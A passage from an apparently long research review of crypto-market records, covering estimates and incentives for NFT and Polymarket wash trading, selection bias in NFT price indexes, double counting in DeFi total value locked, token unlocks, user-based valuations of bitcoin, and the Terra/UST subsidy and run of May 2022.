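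| Hemenway Falk and colleagues | OpenSea; Blur; LooksRare, 2021–24 | 31%; 41%; 41% | 26%; 58%; 96% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Wash trades on LooksRare were few but very large. In Hemenway Falk and colleagues' data, the marketplace had 1.6% of the trades and 52% of the value, so it has little effect on a count of trades but a large effect on their total value. The paper's headline averages, which put wash trading at 38% of trades and 60% of value, give each of the three marketplaces equal weight. Pooling all the trades gives 33% and 68%.

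The period a study covers matters for the same reason. LooksRare opened in January 2022, so studies with data ending in 2021 could not include it, and their low estimates may have been right for the market they covered.

Estimates of wash trading on OpenSea differ mostly because studies define it differently. *A Game of NFTs* puts it at 0.49% of value, Barbon and Ranaldo at about 2%, and Hemenway Falk and colleagues at 26%. In the Hemenway Falk data, trades back and forth between two wallets account for only 0.7% of OpenSea's value, and repeated purchases of the same token for 5.1%, while the test for a common source of money flags 22.4%. The 26% estimate therefore depends on how far one trusts that test. The test hardly matters for LooksRare, where back-and-forth trades alone make up 92.6% of value.

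Niu and colleagues also report a share of about 25% for OpenSea, but this is not independent confirmation. Their data show 37 billion ether of trading there, about 6,000 times the amount that Hemenway Falk and colleagues found in a similar number of trades, so there must be an error in the prices. Both studies find about 10 million ether of trading on LooksRare, so Niu and colleagues' figures for that marketplace don't have this problem.

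Chen and colleagues conclude that people have overrated the financial impact of wash trading on popular collections, but their total of $8.9 million is clearly too low. Their introduction describes two sales of a single Meebits token between the same two wallets, for 14,700 and 15,000 ether, which would come to $36 million even at the June 2022 price of about $1,216 per ether. Their strict rules make false accusations less likely but evidently miss some of the largest cases.

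### Why would anyone pay fees to trade with himself?

LooksRare and X2Y2 gave traders newly issued tokens each day in proportion to their trading volume. Suppose a marketplace hands out rewards worth R dollars a day and charges a fee of f on every dollar traded. If total volume is V, a wash trader who owns both wallets earns R/V for each dollar he trades and pays f. He makes money as long as

R / V > f, or V < R / f

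With rewards of $1 million a day and a 2% fee, the limit on daily volume is $50 million. If volume is only $20 million, each dollar of fake trading earns 5 cents and costs 2 cents in fees. More people then join in, or the same people trade more, until the reward per dollar just covers the fee.

Genuine trades count toward V too. If customers trade G dollars for their own reasons, fake volume can reach R/f − G dollars, which is a fraction 1 − fG/R of the total. With $5 million of genuine trading, fake trades could make up the other $45 million, or 90% of the total. So almost all the trading on a small marketplace with generous rewards can be fake, even if its real customers behave normally.

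R/f is an upper limit, and a large wash trader stops before volume reaches it because each extra trade reduces the rewards on his other trades. If n equally large wash traders each maximize their own profit and there is no genuine volume, total volume settles at (n − 1)/n of that limit. In the example, that is $25 million with two traders and $45 million with ten. Blockchain fees and any royalties owed to artists lower the limit further, as does the risk that the reward token loses value before the trader can sell it.

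LooksRare's rewards could exceed its fee on a wash trade, in which the same person is both buyer and seller. After a Bored Ape, one of a popular series of cartoon pictures, sold there for 91 ether, the buyer and the seller each received about $3,500 in tokens, according to Chen and colleagues. LooksRare's 2% fee was 1.82 ether. A person on both sides of the sale would have made a profit, before other costs, if ether cost less than about $3,850, as it did throughout LooksRare's first year. Wash trading in Chen and colleagues' data peaked the day after the marketplace opened.

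LooksRare later reduced its rewards in stages. Niu and colleagues found that wash trading stayed above 92% of volume from January to April 2022, then dropped after a large cut in May. By January 2023 it had fallen to 69.5%, from a peak of 98.2%. The formula predicts a fall, but for one this large, the ceiling would have had to drop from about 56 times genuine volume to about 3 times. The crypto crash of 2022 also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reward cut.

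Comparing marketplaces also suggests that rewards encouraged wash trading. LooksRare and X2Y2, which paid users for trading volume, had by far the highest shares of wash trading in Niu and colleagues' data. X2Y2's fee was only 0.5%, a quarter of LooksRare's, so a dollar of rewards could cover the fees on four times as much trading. The study treats Blur as a marketplace without rewards, but Hemenway Falk and colleagues describe its aggressive incentives, so OpenSea is the better comparison. However, OpenSea had more genuine customers and a higher fee, so rewards may not explain the whole difference.

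Some wash traders had other motives. *A Deep Dive into NFT Whales* notes that OpenSea required 100 ether of trading before it would verify a new collection, which gave creators a reason to wash trade their own work. On the exchanges IDEX and EtherDelta, wash trading was especially common early and late in a token's trading life, perhaps because someone wanted to draw attention to the token. Each picture in OG:Crystal, a series of digital artworks, changed shape when it gained a new owner, so some buyers passed pictures back and forth between two wallets to improve them. In 96% of cases, the wash trading stopped once the picture had reached its final form.

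### Did the fake volume fool buyers?

Traders who wash trade only to earn rewards don't need to mislead buyers. Wash trades meant to raise an NFT's resale price should affect later prices, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

Chen and colleagues found that when an ordinary sale followed a burst of wash trades, it came about 21 days later on average, roughly six days sooner than usual. In 1,752 cases where that sale at least covered the earlier fees, the wash traders made a profit about 60% of the time, not counting rewards. In one case, two wallets traded an OG:Crystal six times at prices between 0.06 and 0.09 ether, and it then sold for 1 ether.

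The cases don't show that the fake trades caused the higher prices. The researchers selected them partly by the size of the next sale, which favors profitable ones, and an OG:Crystal's picture changes after several sales. Wash traders also accepted less than the previous sale price 49% of the time, compared with 37% for other owners, which could explain why they sold faster. The study's $4 million estimate of later buyers' losses is weaker still because it counts price rises after the wash trades as losses, even though some of those buyers resold at the higher prices.

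Hemenway Falk and colleagues found that the median price on Blur was 0.0189 ether in collections with wash trading and 0.0131 in those without. The difference was small on OpenSea, and on LooksRare the median was higher in collections without wash trading. The median group of wash traders made about zero trading profit on all three marketplaces, as one would expect if most of them were after rewards.

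The best evidence that wash trading didn't mislead buyers comes from Oh, who followed daily prices and volume in 558 collections that had sold out when first issued. Wash trading was followed by slightly lower returns, a difference too small to matter economically, and had no significant effect on later volume. In the same tests, a one-standard-deviation increase in purchases by insiders, meaning wallets that had received free items from the creators, was followed by daily returns about four percentage points higher. So the tests could have detected a large effect of wash trading, at least in collections that were already successful. Buyers of obscure collections may have been easier to mislead.

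Oh suggests that wash trading did not mislead buyers because NFT traders exposed it publicly. Anyone could see the same two wallets passing a token back and forth, and analysts published methods for filtering out such trades. Tošić and colleagues cite a report by Dune, a crypto data company, that wash trades made up as much as 80% of NFT volume at their peak in January 2022. Barbon and Ranaldo later used Dune's data to test whether wash trading predicts crashes (see "Can a crash be forecast from these records?").

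Customers of centralized exchanges had no public ledger on which to check trades. Cong and colleagues found that fake volume improved exchanges' positions in public rankings and temporarily distorted prices. The public ledger made wash trading easier, but it also helped analysts exclude fake trades from volume figures.

### Meme coins and prediction markets

Wash trading continued after the NFT boom, and some of it became much harder to spot. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream (2025)* first searched the price and volume histories of meme coins and found 3,264 suspicious episodes in 377 tokens. Wallet records then provided strong evidence of wash trading in 1,014 of those episodes (31%), across 282 tokens. The rest may have been honest trading or better-hidden wash trading, so price and volume data alone were not enough to show which episodes were fake.

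About three-quarters of the wash trading found in that study showed up only in the test for risk-free positions. Searching for loops may not help with many newer tokens, because people often trade them against a pool of assets held by a smart contract. Victor and Weintraud pointed out that such trades have no second trader to find. Wash trading may also be an early sign of a "rug pull", in which a token's creators run off with investors' money. *Early Rug Pull Warning for BSC Meme Tokens* (2026) uses wash-trading patterns to look for these.

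The most detailed recent study covers Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, analyzed every trade in its order book from November 2022 to October 2025, a total of 29 billion shares worth $15.5 billion. They gave each wallet a starting score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its trading in markets where it had closed a position at least once. They then updated the scores repeatedly:

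new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of trading partners

The average gives more weight to partners the wallet traded with more. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. An honest dealer may also close every position, but his customers often hold their shares until the event is decided. If they all do, and trade only with him, his score settles at 2/3 and theirs at 1/3. The researchers flagged trades in which both wallets scored above a threshold. They set the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 to separate suspected wash traders from everyone else in each market.

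This method flagged 24% of all shares traded. The proportion rose from mid-2024 to a peak of nearly 60% in December, was below 5% for most of the summer of 2025, and rose again to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, it was 45% in sports markets and 17% in election markets. Fortune (2025) noted that the researchers did not suggest that Polymarket itself was responsible.

Polymarket charged no trading fee during this period, so f was zero and the formula sets no upper limit. Traders had no guaranteed reward, but they expected the company to issue a token and give some of it to active users, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would. They still had to commit time and capital, and they occasionally lost money when a stranger's order got in between their own. One network of 1,028 wallets traded shares worth $407 million and lost $511 in total.

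Producing volume was even cheaper when shares were priced at a tenth of a cent, because $100 buys 100,000 of them. Polymarket put a dollar sign in front of the number of shares traded, so a $100 purchase could look like $100,000 of trading. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election, people traded 326.5 million shares for $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of the volume.

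The wash traders also used more elaborate patterns than those in most NFT studies. One batch of 95 shares passed through 985 trades among 16 wallets before somebody sold it back to the market. Others used thousands of wallets, mixed in genuine bets, or kept a few shares so that they never fully closed a position. When Sirolly and colleagues ran Victor and Weintraud's loop-based method on the same data, it caught only 26.5% of the volume they had flagged. Older estimates from other markets may therefore have missed a lot of wash trading if traders there used similar patterns.

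The 24% figure also depends on judgment. A fixed threshold of 0.99 would flag 18% of volume, and one of 0.9 would flag 29%. The method missed a group of about 1,800 wallets that the researchers had identified by other means. It detected no wash trading in the main markets on the 2024 US presidential election, where the research firm Chaos Labs had estimated it at about a third.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) reports a median wash share of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets, with a maximum of 22.2%. The paper calls this a lower bound, since its test doesn't cover schemes involving many wallets. The median is also a poor guide to the total when wash trading is concentrated in a few markets. Sirolly and colleagues, for example, found none in more than 90% of markets, so their median was zero.

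Fake volume on Polymarket could mislead people who never trade there. Readers often take heavy trading as a sign that many people back a forecast, and the site's home page ranks markets by volume over the past day. Sirolly and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts became less accurate. They suggest relying more on open interest, the total value of shares outstanding in undecided markets. A wash trader can create volume repeatedly with the same $100, but he has to tie up more money to raise open interest.

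## How did prices come to support themselves?

Even without fake trades, the record can mislead about what crypto assets were worth, because genuine sales, deposits and user counts depend partly on the asset's own price. A valuation is reflexive when it rests on figures that the price itself has raised, so that the higher price seems justified. Several popular measures of crypto's value worked this way, and AI share prices and order backlogs may raise the same problem (see "Which findings on valuation, hype and runs carry over to AI investment?"). Showing that prices inflated a figure is usually easier than showing that people then paid more because of it.

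### Sales that hid the losses

Selection neglect means treating the prices of assets that sold as typical of those that did not. Suppose ten collectors each paid $1,000 for an NFT. Five of the NFTs are now worth $1,200 and five are worth $600, so their average value has fallen by 10%. If owners refuse to sell at a loss, only the first five sell, and anyone who looks only at sales sees a 20% gain.

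Huang and Goetzmann tested for this with SuperRare's records of bids, asking prices and sales. Their ordinary price index uses works that sold at least twice and finds the monthly market returns that best fit the gains between purchase and resale. Besides the rough correction based on bids and asks, they built a corrected index that takes account of how likely each work was to sell. It assumes that

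log value this month = log value last month + market return + random change

A second equation relates the chance that a work sells to its owner's gain or loss since buying it and how long they have held it. A program fills in plausible values for the works that did not sell, re-estimates both equations, and repeats this until the estimates settle. The estimated chance of a sale jumped once a work was worth more than its owner had paid, so the lack of a sale suggests that the work had lost value.

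The corrected index dropped sharply after September 2021, earlier and faster than the ordinary index, which peaked in October. As the market weakened, most of the remaining sales were of works that had kept their value. In late summer 2021, the typical work that sold went for 82% more than the estimated value of a typical unsold one.

Owners whose works had probably lost value since purchase set asking prices about 25% higher than owners with gains, after allowing for the artist, the month and the work's estimated value. Huang and Goetzmann attribute this to reluctance to accept a loss. But buyers who paid high prices may have seen qualities in the work that the estimate missed, which would explain part of the difference.

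To find out whether buyers noticed the bias, they compared each month's number of sales with two figures for the previous six months. R is the log return on the corrected index. S is the gap between the ordinary and corrected returns, measured in standard deviations from its average. When R was positive, they found

log(sales) = constant + 0.783 × R + S × (0.736 × R − 0.564)

When the gap was average, a doubling of prices went with about 72% more sales. When the gap was one standard deviation wider, the coefficient on R rose from 0.783 to 1.519, so trading responded almost twice as strongly to past gains. After price falls, a wider gap reduced the coefficient from 0.783 to 0.249, as if buyers had partly failed to notice the falls. Huang and Goetzmann conclude that selection neglect sped up the boom and delayed the crash.

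This near doubling does not mean that trading itself doubled, because with the −0.564 in the equation, a wider gap went with more sales only if corrected prices had more than doubled in six months. Huang and Goetzmann explain that the gap tended to widen when the market was drying up. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to tell whether the gap influenced buyers or just reflected the state of the market. The regression also covers only 44 months, or about seven separate six-month periods. The result did survive one useful check. When Huang and Goetzmann rebuilt the ordinary index using only sales that traders could have seen at the time, the response to past gains more than doubled.

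Buyers paid less than the asking price in about 40% of sales. Huang and Goetzmann looked for people who did so often, and for people who bid across a wide range of prices, which suggests that they knew the whole market. Both groups cut back more than other buyers when prices fell. On works they resold, buyers who always paid less than the asking price earned about 7.1 percentage points a month more than those who never did.

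When the calculation included unsold works, the advantage shrank to 0.2 points a month, and the wide-ranging bidders' advantage shrank by more than 80%. These lower figures probably understate their skill, because more than four-fifths of the holdings were unsold and the calculation gave each unsold work the market's return, regardless of who had chosen it. But buying at low prices raises returns whether or not the buyer has noticed any bias in past sales.

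The bias may also be smaller outside SuperRare's curated market. Huang and Goetzmann cite Borri and colleagues' study of five major NFT collections, where the correction made a significant difference to average returns in only three. Borri and colleagues called the difference, 1% to 3% a week, economically insignificant. The disagreement is partly about what counts as small, since even 1% a week compounds to 68% over a year.

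### Counting the same deposit twice

Total value locked (TVL), as usually reported, is the value of all assets deposited in DeFi programs. Investors use it to judge the size of a DeFi service, much as they might look at the assets a fund manages. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Piercing the Veil of TVL* how it can count the same money repeatedly.

Suppose an investor has $1,000 of staked ether, which is ether locked up to help run the Ethereum network in return for rewards. She deposits it with Lido, a staking service, and receives a "wrapped" token, which is a claim on the deposit. She then deposits the token with MakerDAO, a lending service, which lets her borrow up to $571 in its stablecoin, DAI.

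| Event | Held by Lido | Held by MakerDAO | Total value locked | Value behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She deposits the staked ether | $1,000 | – | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She deposits the wrapped token | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Ether falls by 25% | $750 | $750 | $1,500 | $750 |

An accountant combining the books of two related companies would cancel the wrapped token, because Lido owes it and MakerDAO holds it, but the usual total includes it. The investor can also deposit her borrowed DAI in another service, receive a new token for it, and repeat the process. Luo and colleagues give an example with six large services in which $1,000 of ether produces $4,747 of total value locked.

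"Piercing the Veil of TVL: DeFi Reappraised" proposes a measure called total value redeemable, which counts only tokens that are not claims on other tokens. These include blockchains' own currencies, such as ether, tokens that give voting rights over a service, and stablecoins backed by assets outside crypto. Across 3,570 services, total value locked exceeded total value redeemable by $139.87 billion on 2 December 2021, near the top of the boom. Total value locked was about twice total value redeemable, so roughly half of the reported value was double counting. DeFiLlama, the website that supplied the data, corrects for double counting by removing entire services, which can exclude genuine deposits of ether and still miss some double counting.

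Luo and colleagues' measure removes the double counting but still depends on crypto prices. If the price of ether doubles, the redeemable value of all the ether on deposit doubles, even if nobody has deposited anything new. The measure therefore doesn't separate price rises from inflows of money.

Double counting also grew when prices rose. The ratio of locked to redeemable value had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the price of ether. Borrowing is one possible explanation, because investors can borrow more when their collateral rises in price. If the price of ether doubled, the investor in the example could borrow another $571 and buy more ether, which would help push the price up. The correlation fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the ratio and the price both rose and fell with the same boom. The share of double counting fell after the collapse of Terra (see "How did Terra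 pay for its growth, and who escaped its collapse?").

Some analysts compare a DeFi service's total value locked with the market value of its token. Double counting inflates total value locked, which makes the token look cheap. This could attract buyers, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether it did. Reusing a deposit is not deceptive in itself, because the wrapped token at MakerDAO secures a loan. Total value locked may be a reasonable measure of activity in DeFi, but it greatly overstates how much money people have put in.

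### When lenders sell the collateral

A DeFi lender usually doesn't know who its borrowers are, so it relies on their collateral. Suppose a debt must stay below 80% of the collateral's value. A borrower deposits 10 ether worth $1,000 each and borrows $7,500. If ether drops to $900, the collateral is worth $9,000 and the debt limit falls to $7,200, so the loan is over the limit.

Anyone may now repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral at a discount. This is called a liquidation. If the rules allow repayment of half the debt with a 5% bonus, the liquidator pays $3,750 and receives ether worth about $3,938. He sells the ether immediately to lock in the profit. His sale pushes the price down a little further, which may put the next borrower in breach.

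If every 1% fall in the price forces sales that lower it by another k%, an initial fall of x% grows to

x × (1 + k + k² + …) = x / (1 − k)

A 10% fall becomes 12.5% when k is 0.2 and 20% when k is 0.5. If k reaches 1, each fall triggers enough sales to cause another of the same size, until the vulnerable loans run out or new buyers step in. The value of k is higher when many borrowers are close to their limits and few people want to buy. It can therefore rise during a boom as borrowers take on larger loans against their gains, without any visible change in the price.

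Luo and colleagues simulated how falling ether prices would affect six large services. When ether fell by 25%, total value locked dropped by about $1 billion more than total value redeemable, which they attribute to liquidations involving wrapped and similar tokens. The drop was larger when the rules let liquidators repay more of each loan, while transaction fees made little difference.

Some extra fall would occur even without liquidations, as the last row of the table shows. The simulation also fixed the fall in ether's price in advance, so forced sales could not lower it further. The $1 billion therefore shows how unstable the reported total is but does not measure how much liquidations deepen a crash.

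### A small float and a large valuation

Suppose a project creates 1 billion tokens, locks up 950 million for insiders and lets the other 50 million trade. If the price is $2, journalists may value the project at $2 billion, although the tradable tokens are worth only $100 million. If buyers then spend $5 million and push the price up by 10%, the project's paper value rises by $200 million, though nobody can sell the locked tokens yet.

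The locked tokens become free to sell on set dates, known as unlocks. If a small float had been holding the price up (see "What would each theory of bubbles lead us to find in the records?"), the price should drop as the float grows. Most studies of unlocks come from companies that trade tokens or sell data about them, and they generally report that prices fall. *From Locked to Liquidity*, a study of more than 16,000 unlocks by the trading firm Keyrock, found downward price pressure in about 90% of cases, starting some 30 days before the unlock.

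Other studies also found that much of the price drop came before the unlock. According to a summary on the research platform Smartkarma, an unlock of 1% of a token's supply was accompanied by a 0.3% price drop in the week before and another 0.3% in the week after, with little change on the day. Tokenomist's *Unlock Price Impact* contrasts this with company shares, where the effect is small and comes around the date the lock-up expires. Field and Hanka's study of 1,948 share lock-ups found an abnormal return of −1.5% over the three days around expiry.

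Price falls before an unlock can fit the float theory if insiders find ways to sell early. CryptoSlate's *90% of token unlocks drive prices down, declines begin a month ahead*, a report on the Keyrock study, mentions both early selling and hedging. An insider with locked tokens can hedge by betting against the same token on an exchange, which affects the price much as a sale would.

Other holders may also sell because they expect insiders to do so. The token of Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, lost a quarter of its value around a large unlock in 2023, and DL News reported that most of the selling pressure came from people anticipating the unlock. It is still puzzling that prices react a month before an unlock, since projects often publish their schedules before the tokens start trading.

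The 90% figure probably makes unlocks look more important than they are. *Most Token Unlocks Don't Move the Market*, an analysis of 12,350 unlocks by the data firm The Tie, found that the median unlock was worth only 0.20% of the token's average daily trading volume, and about 96% were worth less than one day's volume. An unlock that small could hardly depress a price for a month, so many of the tokens in Keyrock's study may have been falling anyway. A convincing study would compare each token's price changes in months with and without an unlock. However, wash trading inflates volume, so The Tie's figures understate the size of some unlocks relative to genuine demand.

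Large unlocks do seem to matter more. An earlier study by The Tie, covering more than 350,000 unlocks, found that when an unlock exceeded a day's average volume, the price recovered quickly at first but fell even lower within two weeks (CoinDesk, 2023). One exception was Donald Trump's meme coin, which rose by 10% over the weekend in April 2025 when 40 million more tokens were due for release (Fortune, 2025). It had lost 90% of its value since January, so the price may have already reflected the unlock.

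A change to the unlock schedule is a better test than the unlock itself, because only the change is news. In January 2023, the foundation behind dYdX, a crypto exchange, postponed the first release of insiders' tokens from February to December. The token's price rose when the delay became public, although the total supply had not changed. The float theory would predict this rise, but *Who Keeps a Bubble Alive?* (Dong, Wang and Wu, 2026), which describes the episode, offers a different explanation.

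In this model, a token pays no income and is worth something only while people can resell it. Its sponsor, usually a foundation or core team, must pay to keep the market running. Suppose the tokens are worth $100 million and some maintenance would raise the market's chance of surviving by one percentage point. That maintenance is worth about $1 million to the holders as a group. If it costs $500,000, a sponsor with 60% of the tokens will pay for it because its share of the benefit is $600,000, but a sponsor with 20% will not because its share is only $200,000.

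Investors know this, so the price depends on how much the sponsor keeps. Dong and colleagues show that no positive price can last if the sponsor's share falls below a minimum. If investors learn that the share will fall below that minimum on a future date, the price collapses immediately, since nobody wants to be the last buyer. An unlock can therefore lower the price even if everyone agrees on the token's value and the total supply stays the same.

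The two theories differ over whether it matters who receives the tokens. In the float theory, a larger float should lower the price whoever receives them, provided the recipients are willing to sell. In Dong and colleagues' model, the harm comes from the sponsor reducing its stake. Keyrock found that prices fell most around unlocks for project teams and rose slightly when the tokens went to funds for developing the project. This fits the model, but it also fits the float theory if teams sell a larger share of their tokens than other recipients do. Researchers could follow the recipients' wallets to see who sold, although hedges on centralized exchanges would not appear on-chain.

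Some evidence also supports the conditions that the float theory requires. *The Negative Abnormal Volume Return Relation in Cryptocurrency* (2023) found that when short selling was difficult, crypto assets with unusually heavy trading later earned lower returns. The paper treats heavy trading as a sign of disagreement, so the result is consistent with optimists having pushed the price too high. But heavy trading may also be fake, and the finding does not show that a small float made the overpricing worse.

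### Valuing a network by its users

A token with no income may still be useful if many people accept it, so some analysts have tried to estimate its value from the number of users. Metcalfe's law, proposed in the 1980s, holds that a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. The reasoning is that n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the pairs. However, most users want to deal with only a small fraction of the others.

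*Exchange Rate Determination for Cryptocurrency Mergers* (2026) lists four versions of the law, including one in which value grows in proportion to the number of users. If the number of users grows tenfold, the network's value rises tenfold under the proportional version and a hundredfold under Metcalfe's.

Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?*, estimated the relationship from daily data for July 2010 to February 2018, using active Bitcoin addresses to represent users. They found

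market value ∝ users^1.69

so that doubling the number of users multiplied the value by about 3.2. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of bitcoin's market value. Three versions of it implied values of $22 billion, $33 billion and $44 billion in early 2018, when the actual market value was $170 billion. Wheatley and colleagues concluded that bitcoin was worth at most about a quarter of its price.

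The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Wheatley and colleagues warn that two series often match closely just because both have grown over time. One person may use many addresses, so counting addresses can overstate the number of users. Wheatley and colleagues also chose the parameters for two of the three versions by eye. They acknowledge that a jump in the price can attract users. They smoothed the user numbers to reduce this problem, but smoothing can't remove an effect that builds up over a boom lasting a year or more.

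Later evidence suggests that this effect is strong. In *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices*, Auer, Cornelli and colleagues (2022) studied more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022. The number of users correlated with the price of bitcoin at more than 0.9, and user numbers rose about two months after the price did, on average.

Since a third factor could have driven both the price and the number of new users, Auer and colleagues looked at China's crackdown on bitcoin mining in mid-2021 and the unrest in Kazakhstan, another mining center, in early 2022. Both events moved the price for reasons unrelated to user numbers in other countries, and in both cases the price change significantly affected how many new users joined. But the events also made headlines, which may have influenced people directly. Auer and colleagues counted users of exchange apps, many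 of whom trade off-chain and never appear among the active addresses in Wheatley and colleagues' data.

Influence may also run from users to the price. *Dissection of Bitcoin’s Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (2018) cites earlier work by Garcia and colleagues, who found feedback loops between bitcoin's price, its number of users and web searches for it. This is better evidence of a full loop than Luo and colleagues provide for total value locked, but it does not show that buyers relied on Metcalfe's law.

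Suppose bitcoin's price rises by 10% for no good reason, and this attracts 4% more users. With an exponent of 1.69, the formula's estimate of bitcoin's value rises by about 7%, so most of the unjustified rise looks justified. Because this error makes high prices look more reasonable than they are, it does not undermine Wheatley and colleagues' conclusion that bitcoin was overvalued in early 2018. But it is a serious problem for anyone who uses growing user numbers to defend a price during a boom.

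## How did Terra pay for its growth, and who escaped its collapse?

Terraform Labs, the company behind the Terra blockchain, could turn a rising token price into money and spend it on attracting more users. Terra's two main tokens were together worth more than $50 billion in the spring of 2022 and almost nothing by mid-May. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) combined 228 million blockchain transactions with trading data from 19 centralized exchanges to identify which wallets withdrew money first and how prices changed as they did.

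### A savings account that paid 19.5%

Issuers of the largest stablecoins back them with dollars or government bonds. Terraform's dollar stablecoin, UST, instead relied on a smart contract that would always exchange one UST for $1 worth of LUNA, Terra's own currency, or $1 worth of LUNA for one UST. If UST slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for $1 of LUNA, sell the LUNA and make two cents before fees. The contract destroyed the UST it took in, which reduced the supply and helped the price recover. It paid traders in newly created LUNA, so existing LUNA holders bore the cost.

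Most UST ended up in Anchor, a DeFi savings and lending program that opened in March 2021 and paid depositors about 19.5% a year. The main lending services on Ethereum were paying 2–3% on stablecoins in early 2022. Anchor charged its borrowers

interest rate = 2% + 42% × (loans / deposits)

If loans equaled a quarter of deposits, borrowers would pay 12.5% interest, or only 3.1% of deposits. Anchor also collected the rewards that borrowers' collateral earned, but the two together were not enough, and Terraform made up the difference.

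Anchor also subsidized borrowers, by giving them free tokens. Liu and colleagues found that, with these tokens counted, borrowing always cost less than depositors earned. People therefore borrowed UST from Anchor and deposited it back. These loans made up 20% to 60% of the total, so Anchor's deposits overstated how much money savers had brought in (see "How did prices come to support themselves?" for other double counting).

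Terraform could afford all this because it had kept about 812 million of the first billion LUNA. The subsidy attracted depositors, who needed UST. Terraform exchanged some of its LUNA for new UST and sold that UST to the depositors. The exchange destroyed the LUNA, which made the rest scarcer and supported its price. The higher the price, the more UST Terraform could get for each LUNA it had left, and it could use some of that UST to pay the subsidy. A million LUNA would have produced $800,000 of UST at the price investors paid in January 2019, and $119 million at the peak in April 2022.

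The supply of UST grew from about 2.5 billion in early November 2021 to 18.5 billion by May 2022, and about 12 billion of it was in Anchor. Terraform controlled nearly all of the 26 wallets that carried out 90% of the exchanges of LUNA for UST. Terraform put $71 million into Anchor's reserve in July 2021, and a related foundation added $510 million in February 2022. Both payments came from exchanging LUNA for UST.

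The evidence is strong that the subsidy brought in deposits, since most wallets that ever used Anchor did so on their first day on Terra. Its effect on LUNA's price is less certain because other crypto prices also rose for much of 2021. Creating UST should not have made LUNA more valuable, because each dollar of LUNA destroyed added a dollar of UST that could later be redeemed for new LUNA, diluting the remaining holders. The loop therefore depended on investors who noticed the shrinking supply of LUNA but overlooked the growing debt.

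Young platforms often subsidize customers in the hope of charging them later, and AI services may be doing so now (see "Which findings on valuation, hype and runs carry over to AI investment?"). But Anchor's customers did not go on to use much else on Terra. By April 2022 the subsidy cost $6 million a day, enough to use up the February payment in 85 days. In March, holders of Anchor's token voted to let the deposit rate fall by up to 1.5 percentage points a month from 1 May, so reaching 3% would have taken at least 11 months. The voters had reason to go slowly, since their fees grew with deposits while LUNA holders bore much of the risk.

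### How exchanging UST diluted LUNA

Suppose LUNA's total value is V and people gradually exchange U dollars' worth of UST for it. Each exchange creates new LUNA, which lowers the price, so the next UST brings even more LUNA into existence. If V stays the same throughout,

new supply = old supply × e^(U/V)

With V at $10 billion and U at $5 billion, the supply grows by 65% (a factor of e^0.5) and the price falls by 39%. If the contract had paid out the whole $5 billion at the starting price, the supply would have grown by only 50%.

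LUNA's price need not fall if investors already treat UST as a debt. Suppose they think Terra is worth $15 billion and owes $5 billion to UST holders, so they value LUNA at $10 billion. Exchanging the UST for new LUNA cancels the debt. LUNA's total value rises to $15 billion and its supply grows by 50%, so the price of each LUNA stays the same. Liu and colleagues compare this to warrants that a company issues on its own shares. Rational investors value the shares less when the company issues the warrants, so the price should not change when someone exercises them.

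LUNA's total value collapsed. People who had exchanged UST for LUNA usually wanted dollars, so they sold the LUNA, and other holders had good reason to sell before them. Terra also earned fees from people using UST, and fewer people would want to use a stablecoin that had lost its link to the dollar. Exchanges, Terraform and Terra's administrative wallets accounted for 84% of LUNA's on-chain volume before the crash, so much of the demand for it was probably speculative.

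Between 7 and 13 May, people exchanged 7.42 billion UST for LUNA, worth $4.65 billion at market prices. If LUNA's total value, V, had stayed at $10 billion, these exchanges would have roughly doubled the LUNA supply. Instead, the supply grew from under 1 billion to 5.89 trillion. A falling V could cause growth on this scale. Under the formula, exchanging $5 billion of UST when V is $1 billion multiplies the supply by 148.

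### The run

LUNA's price had been falling since early April, and depositors were leaving Anchor faster than before. On 7 May, two wallets withdrew about 375 million UST, roughly 3% of Anchor's deposits. The table lists the larger steps, including trades on Curve, an on-chain exchange for stablecoins.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May, about 05:00 | Wallet A withdraws 45 million UST and sends it to the exchange Binance |
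| About 12:00 | Wallet B moves 175 million UST to Ethereum but doesn't sell it; other large wallets start leaving |
| 21:44 | Terraform takes 150 million UST out of a trading pool on Curve, as part of a planned move |
| 21:48 | Wallet A withdraws another 85 million and sells it on Curve in one trade, leaving UST 0.8% below $1 |
| Later that evening | Wallet B sells 150 million; the gap reaches 2.5%, then narrows to 0.5% as Terraform buys |
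| 9 May, evening | LUNA's total value falls to the amount of UST outstanding; UST drops to $0.75 |
| 13 May | Exchanges between UST and LUNA stop; UST is below $0.20 and Anchor has under 2 billion left |

Terraform and its foundation spent about $2.5 billion defending UST's $1 price. According to *Complaint* (Snyder, 2026), a lawsuit by the administrator of Terraform's bankrupt estate, Terraform bought over 250 million UST on 7 May and over 1.9 billion between 8 and 10 May. UST stayed close to $1 until the evening of 9 May, so people who sold before then got nearly full price, partly at Terraform's expense. But $2.5 billion could buy back less than 14% of all UST at $1 each, so anyone who expected others to sell had a reason to sell first.

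Withdrawals sped up late on 9 May, when LUNA's total value no longer exceeded the amount of UST. Many people on social media took this to mean that LUNA could no longer back UST. Liu and colleagues point out that this threshold has no special meaning for rational investors, just as it has none when a company's shares are worth as much as its debt. Crossing it could still set off a run if enough people thought it mattered, or expected others to think so.

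Few Anchor depositors escaped by swapping their UST for LUNA. At most 700 million of the 12 billion UST in Anchor went to the swap contract. Its fees rose when many people used it, and LUNA could lose value before they could sell it. Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to the exchange FTX, swapped more than any other Anchor depositor. Its access to FTX probably helped it sell the LUNA quickly.

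### Who left first, and who bought

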